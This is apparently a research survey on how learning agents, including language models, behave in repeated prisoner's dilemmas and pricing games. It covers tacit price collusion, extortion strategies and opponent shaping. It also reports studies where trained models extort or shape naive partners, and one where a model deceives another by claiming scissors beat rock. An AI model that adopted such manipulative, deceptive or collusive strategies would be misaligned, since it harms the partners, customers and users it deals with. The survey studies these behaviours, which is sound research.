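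Goll and colleagues point out that a partner could exploit such a player. Suppose the partner in the same example starts to defect in every round. The player now gets 0 whenever it cooperates, and its estimate for cooperating falls by 0.2% each time. After 400 rounds the estimate is still about 6.7, well above the 3 for defecting, so the player still cooperates nearly always. The partner earns close to 5 per round instead of 3.

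Whether the later cycles occur depends on the discount factor, γ. At a temperature of 1, the learning process has a single balance point, where each player cooperates about 23% of the time regardless of γ. If γ is below about 0.75, the players eventually settle there. Just above that value, the balance point becomes unstable, and a tiny difference between the players leads them into a lasting cycle.

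When player 2 defects almost all the time, it seldom updates its estimate for cooperating, so that estimate lags behind. Once the estimate catches up, player 2 begins to cooperate more. Defecting now gives player 1 a higher reward, and because player 1 defects often, it learns this quickly and almost stops cooperating. Player 2's reward from defecting then drops, which makes it cooperate even more. The players have now swapped roles, and the cycle repeats.

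Patience therefore doesn't support cooperation here as it does for players with memory. A high γ only makes learning less stable.

Earlier mathematical models missed both the long cooperative phase and the cycles. They in effect treated learners as if they updated every estimate in every round, so they predicted that the players would settle down within a few hundred rounds. Goll and colleagues recommend looking at all the learners' estimates as well as their behavior. The players' actions look stable during the cooperative phase, but the slowly rising estimate for defecting can reveal that the phase is temporary.

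### Pricing algorithms

Firms that compete on price face a similar dilemma. They all earn more if prices stay high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the others. If a firm leaves pricing to a learning algorithm, the algorithm may keep prices high and overcharge customers, either because rivals would punish a price cut or because its estimate of what a cut would earn is wrong.

Whether high prices depend on reward and punishment matters in competition law. Bertrand and colleagues, who study self-play, note that antitrust scholars commonly regard prices as collusive when firms sustain them this way. Banchio and Mantegazza show that spontaneous coupling can sustain high prices without such a scheme, and they think this exposes a gap in current policy. Meylahn and Schäfer say that algorithmic collusion is most likely legal under current antitrust rules, so even algorithms that punish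 price cuts may be legal.

In the best-known pricing experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave Q-learners a memory of past prices. Xu and Zhao report that the algorithms learned strategies similar to grim trigger and kept prices above the competitive level. Banchio and Mantegazza explain that Calvano's group examined the strategies as well as the prices because poorly designed algorithms might charge high prices by mistake.

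Meylahn and Schäfer report that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023, and Lambin again in 2024, that cooperative pricing arises largely because the algorithms explore less and less over time. If so, what looks like reward and punishment may be a by-product of learning.

Xu and Zhao show that fading exploration can trap algorithms without memory in a price cycle. Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and one tries a lower price. It wins the whole market, so it raises its estimate of what the lower price earns and keeps charging it. The other seller earns nothing, so it lowers its estimate for the old price until it also switches, and eventually it undercuts its rival. The sellers keep undercutting each other until the winning price earns less than the seller's inflated estimate. Both then jump back to higher prices and start again.

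If exploration fades just as both learners happen to return to the same high price, they can stay there indefinitely, because each has low value estimates for the other prices and no longer tries them. Xu and Zhao prove that any common price can persist in this way, which helps explain why memoryless pricing simulations give such varied results.

This strongly supports the critics where algorithms have no memory. But Bertrand and colleagues, including Calvano, cite a 2023 paper by Calvano's group for the point that algorithms without memory can't learn to retaliate. Evidence that such algorithms overprice by mistake therefore can't show that algorithms that remember past prices do the same.

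Meylahn and Schäfer's results on constant exploration also weaken the more general claim, since their learners remembered only one round and could play win-stay lose-shift most of the time without exploration ever fading. But a two-action dilemma is much simpler than a market with many possible prices, so their result shows only that cooperation through retaliation doesn't require fading exploration. It doesn't establish whether the punishments in a particular pricing experiment were credible. Testing that requires freezing the algorithms and checking whether each one's response to a price cut is a best reply.

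Meylahn and Schäfer also point out that the harm depends on both how high prices are and how long they stay high. Temporary cooperation can therefore do great harm. If the learners in Goll and colleagues' long run had been setting prices, customers could have overpaid for two million rounds before the algorithms stopped cooperating.

Real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing software spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Assad and co-authors, which found that adopting the software raised profit margins only when several competitors used it. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The finding therefore fits the idea that the algorithms weaken competition between stations that use them.

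Xu and Zhao describe this evidence as indirect, and an investigator can't tell retaliation from misjudgement by margins alone. A record of how rivals responded to price cuts would help, but learners without memory can produce the same sequence of retaliation and recovery. The investigator would need access to the algorithms to be certain.

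## How should a player act if it knows its partner is learning?

The learners described so far adapt to their partners but ignore how their partners adapt to them. A player that knows its partner is learning can choose a policy partly to influence what the partner learns. It may then earn more than it would from mutual cooperation, at the partner's expense. If both players reason this way, they are in a new game, where each chooses how to influence the other.

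### Two effects of changing a policy

Suppose player 1 never cooperates after its partner has defected, and cooperates with probability r after its partner has cooperated. Its degree of reciprocity is then r. The partner ignores the past and cooperates in a fraction x of rounds. Over a long game without discounting, player 1 cooperates in a fraction rx of rounds, so the average payoffs per round are

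$$V_1=4x-rx=(4-r)\,x,\qquad V_2=4rx-x=(4r-1)\,x$$

A partner that follows its gradient with learning rate η next moves from x to x′ = x + η(4r − 1). Player 1's payoff after that step depends on r in two ways:

$$\frac{dV_1(r,x')}{dr}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial r}}_{\text{partner held fixed}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x'}\,\frac{dx'}{dr}}_{\text{partner's response}}=-x'+4\eta\,(4-r)$$

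If r and x are both 1/2 and η is 0.1, the partner moves to x′ = 0.6. The first term is −0.6, because returning cooperation directly lowers player 1's payoff. The second is +1.4, because more reciprocity teaches the partner to cooperate more. The terms sum to +0.8, so player 1 should reciprocate more.

An independent learner leaves out the second term. It accounts only for the payoff it loses by returning cooperation, so it lowers r. Once r falls below the threshold of 1/4, both players end up defecting.

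Looking one step ahead isn't always enough to keep player 1 reciprocating. If the partner learns ten times more slowly (η = 0.01), the second term is only 0.14 and the first is −0.51, so player 1 would still stop. The partner's later learning steps would eventually make up for this loss, but player 1 has to include them in its calculation.

### Leaders and followers

Economists study an extreme case of this problem, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then plays a best reply. The most the leader can earn is called the Stackelberg value. In the example above, the follower always cooperates if r is above 1/4 and never cooperates if r is below 1/4. The leader earns 4 − r in the first case and nothing in the second, so it should set r just above 1/4. It then earns almost 3.75 per round and leaves the follower almost nothing.

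The leader's policy is not a best reply to a partner that always cooperates, because always defecting would earn 4 per round, about 0.25 more. The two policies are therefore not an equilibrium. The leader gives up the extra payoff because its partner would learn to defect if the leader stopped reciprocating. An equilibrium test doesn't account for this learning because it holds the partner's policy fixed.

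If the partner's learning rule is fixed and known, player 1 again faces a single-agent problem with an optimal policy, provided the state includes what the partner has learned so far. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) uses the Q-learners' action values as the state. Those values can be any real numbers, so the paper approximates them with a finite grid.

Suppose the partner is a Q-learner without memory that never explores, with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 10, so it cooperates as long as its estimate for cooperating stays above 10. Player 1 can defect at most 68 times in a row without pushing that estimate below 10. After that, player 1 can hold the estimate steady by cooperating in just over half of all rounds. Player 1 then earns about 3.5 per round indefinitely, while its partner earns about 1. If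 the partner explored, it would gradually raise its estimate for defecting, and player 1 would have to cooperate more to keep it cooperating.

How much a leader can gain depends on how the follower learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that in a repeated one-round game, a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, meaning one that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed action would have. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), a leader can do substantially better against "mean-based" learners, which favor whichever action has the best average record. The leader can first build up a record that favors one action, then exploit the follower's reliance on that record. This doesn't work against no-swap-regret learners, which meet the stricter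 standard that they couldn't have gained by replacing one of their actions with another wherever they used it.

These guarantees don't help a leader in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stackelberg value of a single round is 0, because the follower defects whatever the leader commits to. A no-regret learner evaluates its actions against the moves its partner actually made. Against any of those moves, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, so the learner comes to defect almost always. A leader can get its partner to cooperate only if the partner can learn that cooperating now brings rewards later.

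Having more than one follower also weakens the leader. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value.

### Extortion

A leader can also fix the ratio between its own gains and its partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, called this extortion. With an extortion factor of 3, the leader's payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff by three times as much as its partner's does.

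In the running example, mutual defection pays 0, so the extortioner needs V₁ = 3V₂. The formulas above give 4 − r = 3(4r − 1), so r = 7/13, or about 54%. The extortioner never cooperates after a defection. If the partner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the payoffs are

$$V_1=\tfrac{45}{13}\,x\approx 3.46\,x,\qquad V_2=\tfrac{15}{13}\,x\approx 1.15\,x$$

The partner can change x, but not the ratio. The pattern of its cooperation doesn't matter either, because the player returns each cooperative move with the same probability, 7/13. A longer memory therefore doesn't help the partner, and Press and Dyson prove a similar result for memory-one strategies in general.

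A partner that wants to maximize its own payoff should always cooperate, which earns it 1.15 and the extortioner 3.46. A learner with γ = 0.9 should also always cooperate, because cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 now but raises its payoff in the next round by about 1.94 after discounting.

Greater extortion factors bring the extortioner less and less extra, and leave the partner with less reason to cooperate:

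| Extortion factor | Chance of returning cooperation | Extortioner earns | Fully cooperative partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 3.46 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.66 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0 |

Extortion belongs to a larger family of strategies that Press and Dyson call zero-determinant, after the algebra they used to find them. Some of these strategies fix the partner's average payoff. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 2/3 after CD, 1/3 after DC and 0.2 after DD. Its partner then averages exactly 1.5 per round, whatever the partner does. By slowly raising or lowering that payoff in response to the partner's behavior, player 1 could train its partner to behave in almost any way. Player 1 can't fix its own payoff like this.

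Press and Dyson tested extortion against a partner that improves its strategy in small steps. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5, the partner reached full cooperation in all ten runs shown, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. The runs differed in how easily the partner could change each part of its strategy. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens, but they found no exception in many further runs. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) found the same pattern in simulations, where reinforcement learners raised the controlling player's payoff by more than their own as they improved.

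If the partner realizes that the extortioner can change its strategy too, it can refuse to cooperate. Refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 1.15 per round but the extortioner's by 3.46, so the extortioner may settle for a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing is pointless against an extortioner that will never change. A simple learner that can't bargain is therefore easier to extort than a partner that can, however good the learner is at finding best replies.

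Extortion also fails when both players use it. If each insists on three times the other's payoff, both must earn 0. Each returns only 7/13 of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out.

Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, studied a related strategy in a market where firms choose how much to produce. One firm used a zero-determinant strategy that guaranteed it a profit equal to its rivals' average. In their simulations, this led a single learning rival to collude, but it failed to do so with two.

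### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

An extortioner's strategy is fixed in advance. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, instead built the partner's response into the learning rule itself. The method, LOLA, was an early example of what researchers now call opponent shaping. A LOLA player assumes that its partner will take one ordinary gradient step, and chooses its own step to increase the payoff it expects afterwards. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, α is the player's learning rate and η is its partner's, the update is

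$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\alpha\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\eta\left(\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\right)\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\right]$$

The first term is the independent learner's gradient. In the second term, the mixed derivative measures how much a change in the player's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. The last factor measures how much the player would benefit from a change in the partner's policy.

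With r = x = 1/2 and η = 0.1, as above, the bracket is −0.5 + 0.1 × 4 × 3.5 = 0.9. The exact figure was 0.8. The two differ because LOLA calculates the loss from reciprocating at the partner's current rate of cooperation (0.5) instead of the rate after its next step (0.6). *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2018) shows that the term Foerster's group left out matters for stability.

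Two LOLA players usually learn tit-for-tat in the repeated dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, whereas independent gradient learners tend to defect. But LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this as an inconsistency and calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA's extra term can also push players away from a stable point at which neither could gain by a small change.

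Newer methods avoid predicting the partner's next step. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use one called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is than the policy's average action. With two players, player 1 replaces its own advantage at time t with

$$A_1^*(t)=A_1(t)+\beta\gamma\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_1(k)\Big]A_2(t)$$

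where β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent rounds have gone better than expected for player 1, the bracket is positive and the rule favors actions that also help the partner. If they have gone worse, it favors actions that harm the partner. The rule therefore builds a form of reciprocity directly into learning.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy where companies can spend money on reducing climate risk. It produced the highest total wealth of the methods they compared, with less spending on climate measures. However, they first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective. The original simulation was hardly a dilemma, since even extreme rewards for socially responsible investment made little difference to the outcome.

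### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two extortioners earn nothing if their policies are fixed, but may start cooperating if they keep learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why LOLA works and when it should fail.

In the running example, two extortioners with a factor of 3 each face a partner with a reciprocity of 7/13. That is well above the threshold of 1/4, so each gains by cooperating more. If one starts to forgive a tenth of defections, its payoff rises from 0 to 0.15 and its partner's rises to 0.45. If both do, each gets 0.53. Two players who always defect have no incentive to cooperate more, because neither would return the other's cooperation.

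Meulemans and colleagues studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. They distinguish naive learners, which improve against their partner's current policy, from learning-aware players, which see many games in a row and choose their policy for its effect on how the partner learns. A learning-aware player that began by always defecting learned to extort naive learners. When two players trained this way then learned against each other, they shifted from extortion to cooperation.

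Learning-aware players also came to cooperate in a mixed group that included naive learners. But a group of only learning-aware players stayed in mutual defection. Its members saw no naive learners respond to their behavior, so they couldn't discover that reciprocity teaches a partner to cooperate. In the mixed group, the naive learners give players a reason to move from defection to extortion, and the other learning-aware players then give them a reason to move on to cooperation.

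This account can be tested on LOLA players, which simulate a naive learner that starts from their partner's actual policy. If a player simulates only a few learning steps, the imagined partner still resembles the real one, so the player responds to a fellow extortioner as well as trying to shape it. If it simulates many steps, the imagined partner no longer resembles the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues did find that LOLA players cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The players that looked many steps ahead were trying to extort each other and hadn't learned to defect unconditionally, since a policy trained with 20 steps successfully extorted a new naive learner. Adding the ordinary gradient, which treats the partner as fixed, improved their results.

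These tests used exact payoffs and known policies. In a second set of experiments, the players had to learn from sampled games. This was harder because a naive learner typically updates on a batch of many games at once, so any single action barely affects what it learns. An earlier method gave the current game too much weight relative to later ones, and the whole group defected. Meulemans and colleagues corrected the weights, and the learning-aware players then cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, even though no one told them which kind of partner they had.

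Learning-aware players behaved similarly in a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. They got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, but divided the work more evenly with each other.

### Cooperation in a mixed training pool

The experiments above separate fast, naive learners from slow, learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single agent can play both roles. Its agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a game. This lets them adapt quickly to a partner during a game without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. They also learn slowly across games, because training changes their weights between games.

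They used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues, with games of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed memory-one strategy. The researchers set each fixed strategy by randomly drawing five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves what kind of partner it had.

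The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training methods, on average over ten runs with different random seeds. One was a standard actor-critic method for independent learners. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards. The agent then uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choices toward actions with better predicted results.

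To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart, using the predictive method:

| Step | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent trains only against random fixed strategies | It learns to identify its partner and switch to a best reply within a game |
| 2 | A new agent trains against a frozen copy of the first | The new agent learns to extort it |
| 3 | Two agents that learned extortion train against each other | Both become more cooperative, within games and across training |

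An agent that searches for a best reply during a game can be extorted for the same reason as any other adapting partner. In the second step, the new agent took a larger share of the reward than its partner but earned only about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. An extortioner trained with the actor-critic method earned about 1.25 against its own frozen partner, but its behavior was less regular. The third step was also less reliable with that method. The agents moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

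Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In the first, the researchers told each agent at the start of the game what kind of partner it had. If the partner played a fixed strategy, the agent received that strategy's actual probabilities. If the partner was a learning agent, the agent received a signal identifying it as one. In the second experiment, the agents trained only against another learning agent. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents learn to adapt within a game only if they meet varied partners that they can't identify in advance, and that this adaptation leads them to cooperate.

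The first experiment is the cleaner test because it changed only the information and kept the same pool of partners. The second removed partners and also changed the predictive agents' initial training data from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies to random sequences of actions. The collapse may therefore be partly due to the different initial training as well as the missing partners.

### Would these agents cooperate outside the pool?

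The result shows that ordinary training can produce cooperation without an explicit model of how the partner learns. It's much weaker evidence that agents trained on a wide variety of partners will cooperate in general, as Weis and colleagues hope large pretrained models might. Agents that knew who they were facing defected, and outside an experiment, agents will often have names, owners or records that identify them. The experiment also used a single two-player game, and random strategies made up half the pool of partners. Different proportions or a different kind of partner might change the balance between extorting and being extorted.

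The fixed length of the games is another problem. If players know that round 100 is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Weis and colleagues say that, for their small networks, 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game. If so, cooperation depends partly on the agents' failure to exploit the last round, and a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

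They also analyze where the predictive method can converge. They define a predictive equilibrium as a point where each agent's network makes the best predictions it can of the games that the agents' own policies produce. They prove that, under standard assumptions, there is at least one point where no small change to a network would improve its predictions. The proof doesn't show that the agents cooperate there, or that each plays a best reply among all possible policies. Freezing the final agents and training a new one against each, as in the second step, would directly test whether their cooperation can withstand a partner that looks for weaknesses. Language models may not shape each other in similar ways, since they begin with far more knowledge of their partners and of the game.

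### Choosing a learning rule

If each player can anticipate how the other learns, choosing a learning rule becomes a move in a larger game. No rule is best against every partner. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) illustrates this with two possible partners in a prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates forever if the player's first move is to cooperate, and defects forever otherwise. The other cooperates forever if the first move is to defect, and defects forever otherwise. The player must make the move that fixes its partner's behavior before it can learn which partner it has.

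Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore require the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium, so that neither player can gain by switching to another rule, whatever the game's payoffs turn out to be. They also require the rules to reach a satisfactory payoff, and any advantage from deviating to disappear, within a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required.

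Such a pair of rules provably exists if the players can see each other's actions and rewards. The players first try every pair of actions, then calculate an equilibrium of the one-round game and follow it in every later round. If one player departs from this plan, the other switches to keeping that player's payoff as low as possible.

In the running example, the players try every pair of actions in the first four rounds, then follow the one-round equilibrium and defect forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe a version that aims for the highest total payoff, with payments between the players where necessary. Here no payments are needed, and the players would cooperate from the fifth round. Both versions are equilibria between learning rules, so there can still be more than one equilibrium when players choose learning rules instead of policies.

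The guarantee can fail if players can't see each other's rewards. Brafman and Tennenholtz give two games that look identical to player 1:

| Actions | Game A: player 1, player 2 | Game B: player 1, player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose their first action | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
| Player 1 first, player 2 second | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 second, player 2 first | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| Both choose their second action | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

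The only equilibrium of game A is for both players to choose their second action, and the only equilibrium of game B is for both to choose their first. In game B, player 2 can behave as it would in game A. Player 1 can't tell the two games apart, so it learns to choose its second action, and player 2 earns 10 instead of 9. Because player 2 gains from this manipulation, no pair of rules meets the definition in both games.

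A learning rule should also work after mistakes. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) requires the rules to remain in equilibrium even after either player has failed to follow its rule for a while. This strengthens learning equilibrium much as subgame perfection strengthens Nash equilibrium.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, calculated an equilibrium of this kind for pricing algorithms. Two designers each choose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, with ten possible values for each. The learners then set prices from 0 to 6 for 40,000 rounds. They remember only their rival's last price, and the cheaper seller wins all the customers. Each designer's payoff is its average profit over all the rounds, including any losses from exploration. The researchers simulated each of the million combinations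 40 times.

The only symmetric equilibrium found has a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices varied widely and were only slightly above the competitive level. The designers value every round equally, yet in equilibrium they choose learners that give little weight to future rewards.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high, steady prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and argue that regulators should treat such coordination as explicit collusion. They also say that reducing exploration over time, as most earlier studies did, is not a best reply. But the designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so the simulations didn't directly compare a constant rate with a declining one. The equilibrium might also change if designers could choose algorithms other than Q-learners, such as one that accounts for its rival's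 learning.

In every combination that was best for the two designers jointly, one agent learned fast, explored often and valued the future, while the other learned slowly, explored little and was short-sighted. The slow learner earned more. This resembles a leader and a follower, since the slow learner barely changes and leaves its rival to adapt. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) similarly found that, in simulations of pricing algorithms that start from already trained policies, higher learning rates tended to benefit the opponent more. A designer may therefore gain by making its agent slower to learn, but if both designers do this, neither agent has a rival that readily adapts to it.

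## What happens when language-model agents are trained together?

Language models usually learn to defect when they are trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Independent gradient learners tend to do the same in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Changing the learning rule or the training partners has produced reciprocity, though not in every run. The language models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

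### How a language model differs from a table of values

A Q-learner in the four-state dilemma picks an action by looking up its estimated values for cooperating and defecting. A language model reads a prompt and writes its action as text. The prompt can contain the whole game so far, so the model can follow strategies that need far more than one round of memory.

More memory doesn't reliably increase cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when its prompt showed one past round and 25% when it showed 80. Gemma-3-12B nearly always cooperated at every history length tested.

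Earlier training affects how models respond to the history of play. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds against each other. On average over six games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the last stage.

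Because the models start from human text, the names of the actions also affect how they play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated at or near 100% in the prisoner's dilemma when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, the models mixed the two. Renaming the actions would have made no difference to a tabular learner.

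Language-model agents often interact with copies of themselves. The copies start with the same policy, like the Q-learners that shared a table, but each samples its output separately, so one can defect while the other cooperates. Kant-Q would compare only outcomes in which all copies act alike. Ordinary training rewards each copy for its own payoff, so it can reinforce defection when one copy gains by defecting alone.

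### Prompting a fixed model

Many studies of language models in these games involve no training. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered prompted models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these, or better, and changed their behavior when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models adapted faster than the ten human participants. Its table shows the best model adapting in 3.7 rounds and humans in 5.4, but its findings also include slower adaptation by the models.

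In such a study, only the prompt changes, not the model's weights. The results describe one policy, which may respond to the partner, but they can't show where two learners would end up. The same limit applies to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which found a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In its simulated populations, selection changes how common each kind of agent is, but no model learns from play.

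Prompting can still reveal whether a model cooperates for the sake of future rewards. Liu and colleagues tested this in a public-goods game, where players contribute money to a shared pool or keep it. They gave models the same scripted history and said either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. Keeping the money always pays more in the last round. The models contributed about 74% of the time in the last round and 73% when the game was likely to continue, so their contributions evidently didn't depend on the threat of later punishment.

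### Ordinary training leads to defection

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each play against itself in three games:

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two players each claim a share of some hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. If the claims exceed the supply, the players get shares in proportion to their claims.
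- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 to the other. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines which player values them more, and the players exchange messages before making their claims.

In the two splitting games, the players earn most over time if each leaves the items to whoever values them more.

The training method was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It plays a group of K games with the same random events and compares each game's return with the average of the others. If G is a player's discounted reward from round t onwards, the advantage of its action in game k is

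$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Each player improves its own reward and treats its partner as part of the environment.

Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection payoff and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to tell the truth about their hands but still claim all the coins.

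Piche and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, well above the 1/2 required for grim trigger to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, so impatience doesn't explain the defection. The games lasted a fixed ten rounds, which could have taught the models to defect near the end, but the researchers saw no difference when they made the length random.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with agents that had a shorter memory. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard method, to train two copies of Gemma-2-2B that saw only the previous round's actions. Both copies learned to defect and earned the mutual-defection payoff of 1.00.

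### A learning rule that restores reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping rule that builds a form of reciprocity into learning. In about half the games, the model played an earlier version of itself from a stored pool. Six of eight training runs learned to reciprocate, while the other two became unstable and ended up playing greedily.

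The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the training three times. Average rewards per round were:

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games that share random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
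| *For comparison: both players greedy* | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. Playing against earlier versions of itself helped the model in Split No-Comm, but every run without the Advantage Alignment term still became greedy.

In Split No-Comm, the trained models were harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator. When paired with a greedy partner, they earned 82.0 and the partner earned 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 and its greedy partner earned 141.7. The trained models also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to their partners' 102.7.

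Piche and colleagues tested whether a new model could learn to exploit these models by freezing them and training a new model against each. The new models learned to cooperate. But a new model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted.

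This is close to the best-reply test for equilibrium cooperation, and the Advantage Alignment models did well on it. But the new learner may have missed a better reply, and the test doesn't show that carrying out a punishment is a best reply. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, which competing companies would be unlikely to share. All three runs on another model, Olmo3-7B, with the same settings broke down and produced malformed text.

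### A model that shapes its partner's learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues replaced one of their two learners with a "shaper". Its partner updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games and received a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn how its behavior changed its partner, without knowing the partner's learning rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up earning 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly cut back further. It did just as well against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the game so far wasn't enough to produce this effect.

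The outcome is more extreme than extortion. The average rewards imply payoffs of about 4, 3, 1 and 0, so an extortioner could earn at most about 3.67 per round before its partner would do better by always defecting. The shaper's partner earned far less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting, so it wasn't playing a best reply. It probably defected too rarely by then to learn what defection would earn. If so, the shaper's success depended on its partner failing to learn, which more exploration might correct.

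Shaping led to cooperation when the shaper's rewards favored it. Both players cooperated when the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation was raised to about 6, even though its partner still had the usual incentive to defect. Shaping also helped in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, compared with 3.96 each for a shaper and its partner.

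### What a model learns from its training partner

A 2026 experiment separates the effect of the partner from that of the learning rule. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to set prices against a rival. Their price index is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. After training, they paired each model with a copy of itself, forced one to cut its price, and compared the result with an identical market where no one had cut. The results below come from one run of each kind:

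| Training partner | Price index against a copy | Copy's response to a 10% price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | None | No clear gain |
| Tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last price | 1.17 | None | Yes |
| A cheater that often undercuts | 1.16 | Matches the cut in full | No |

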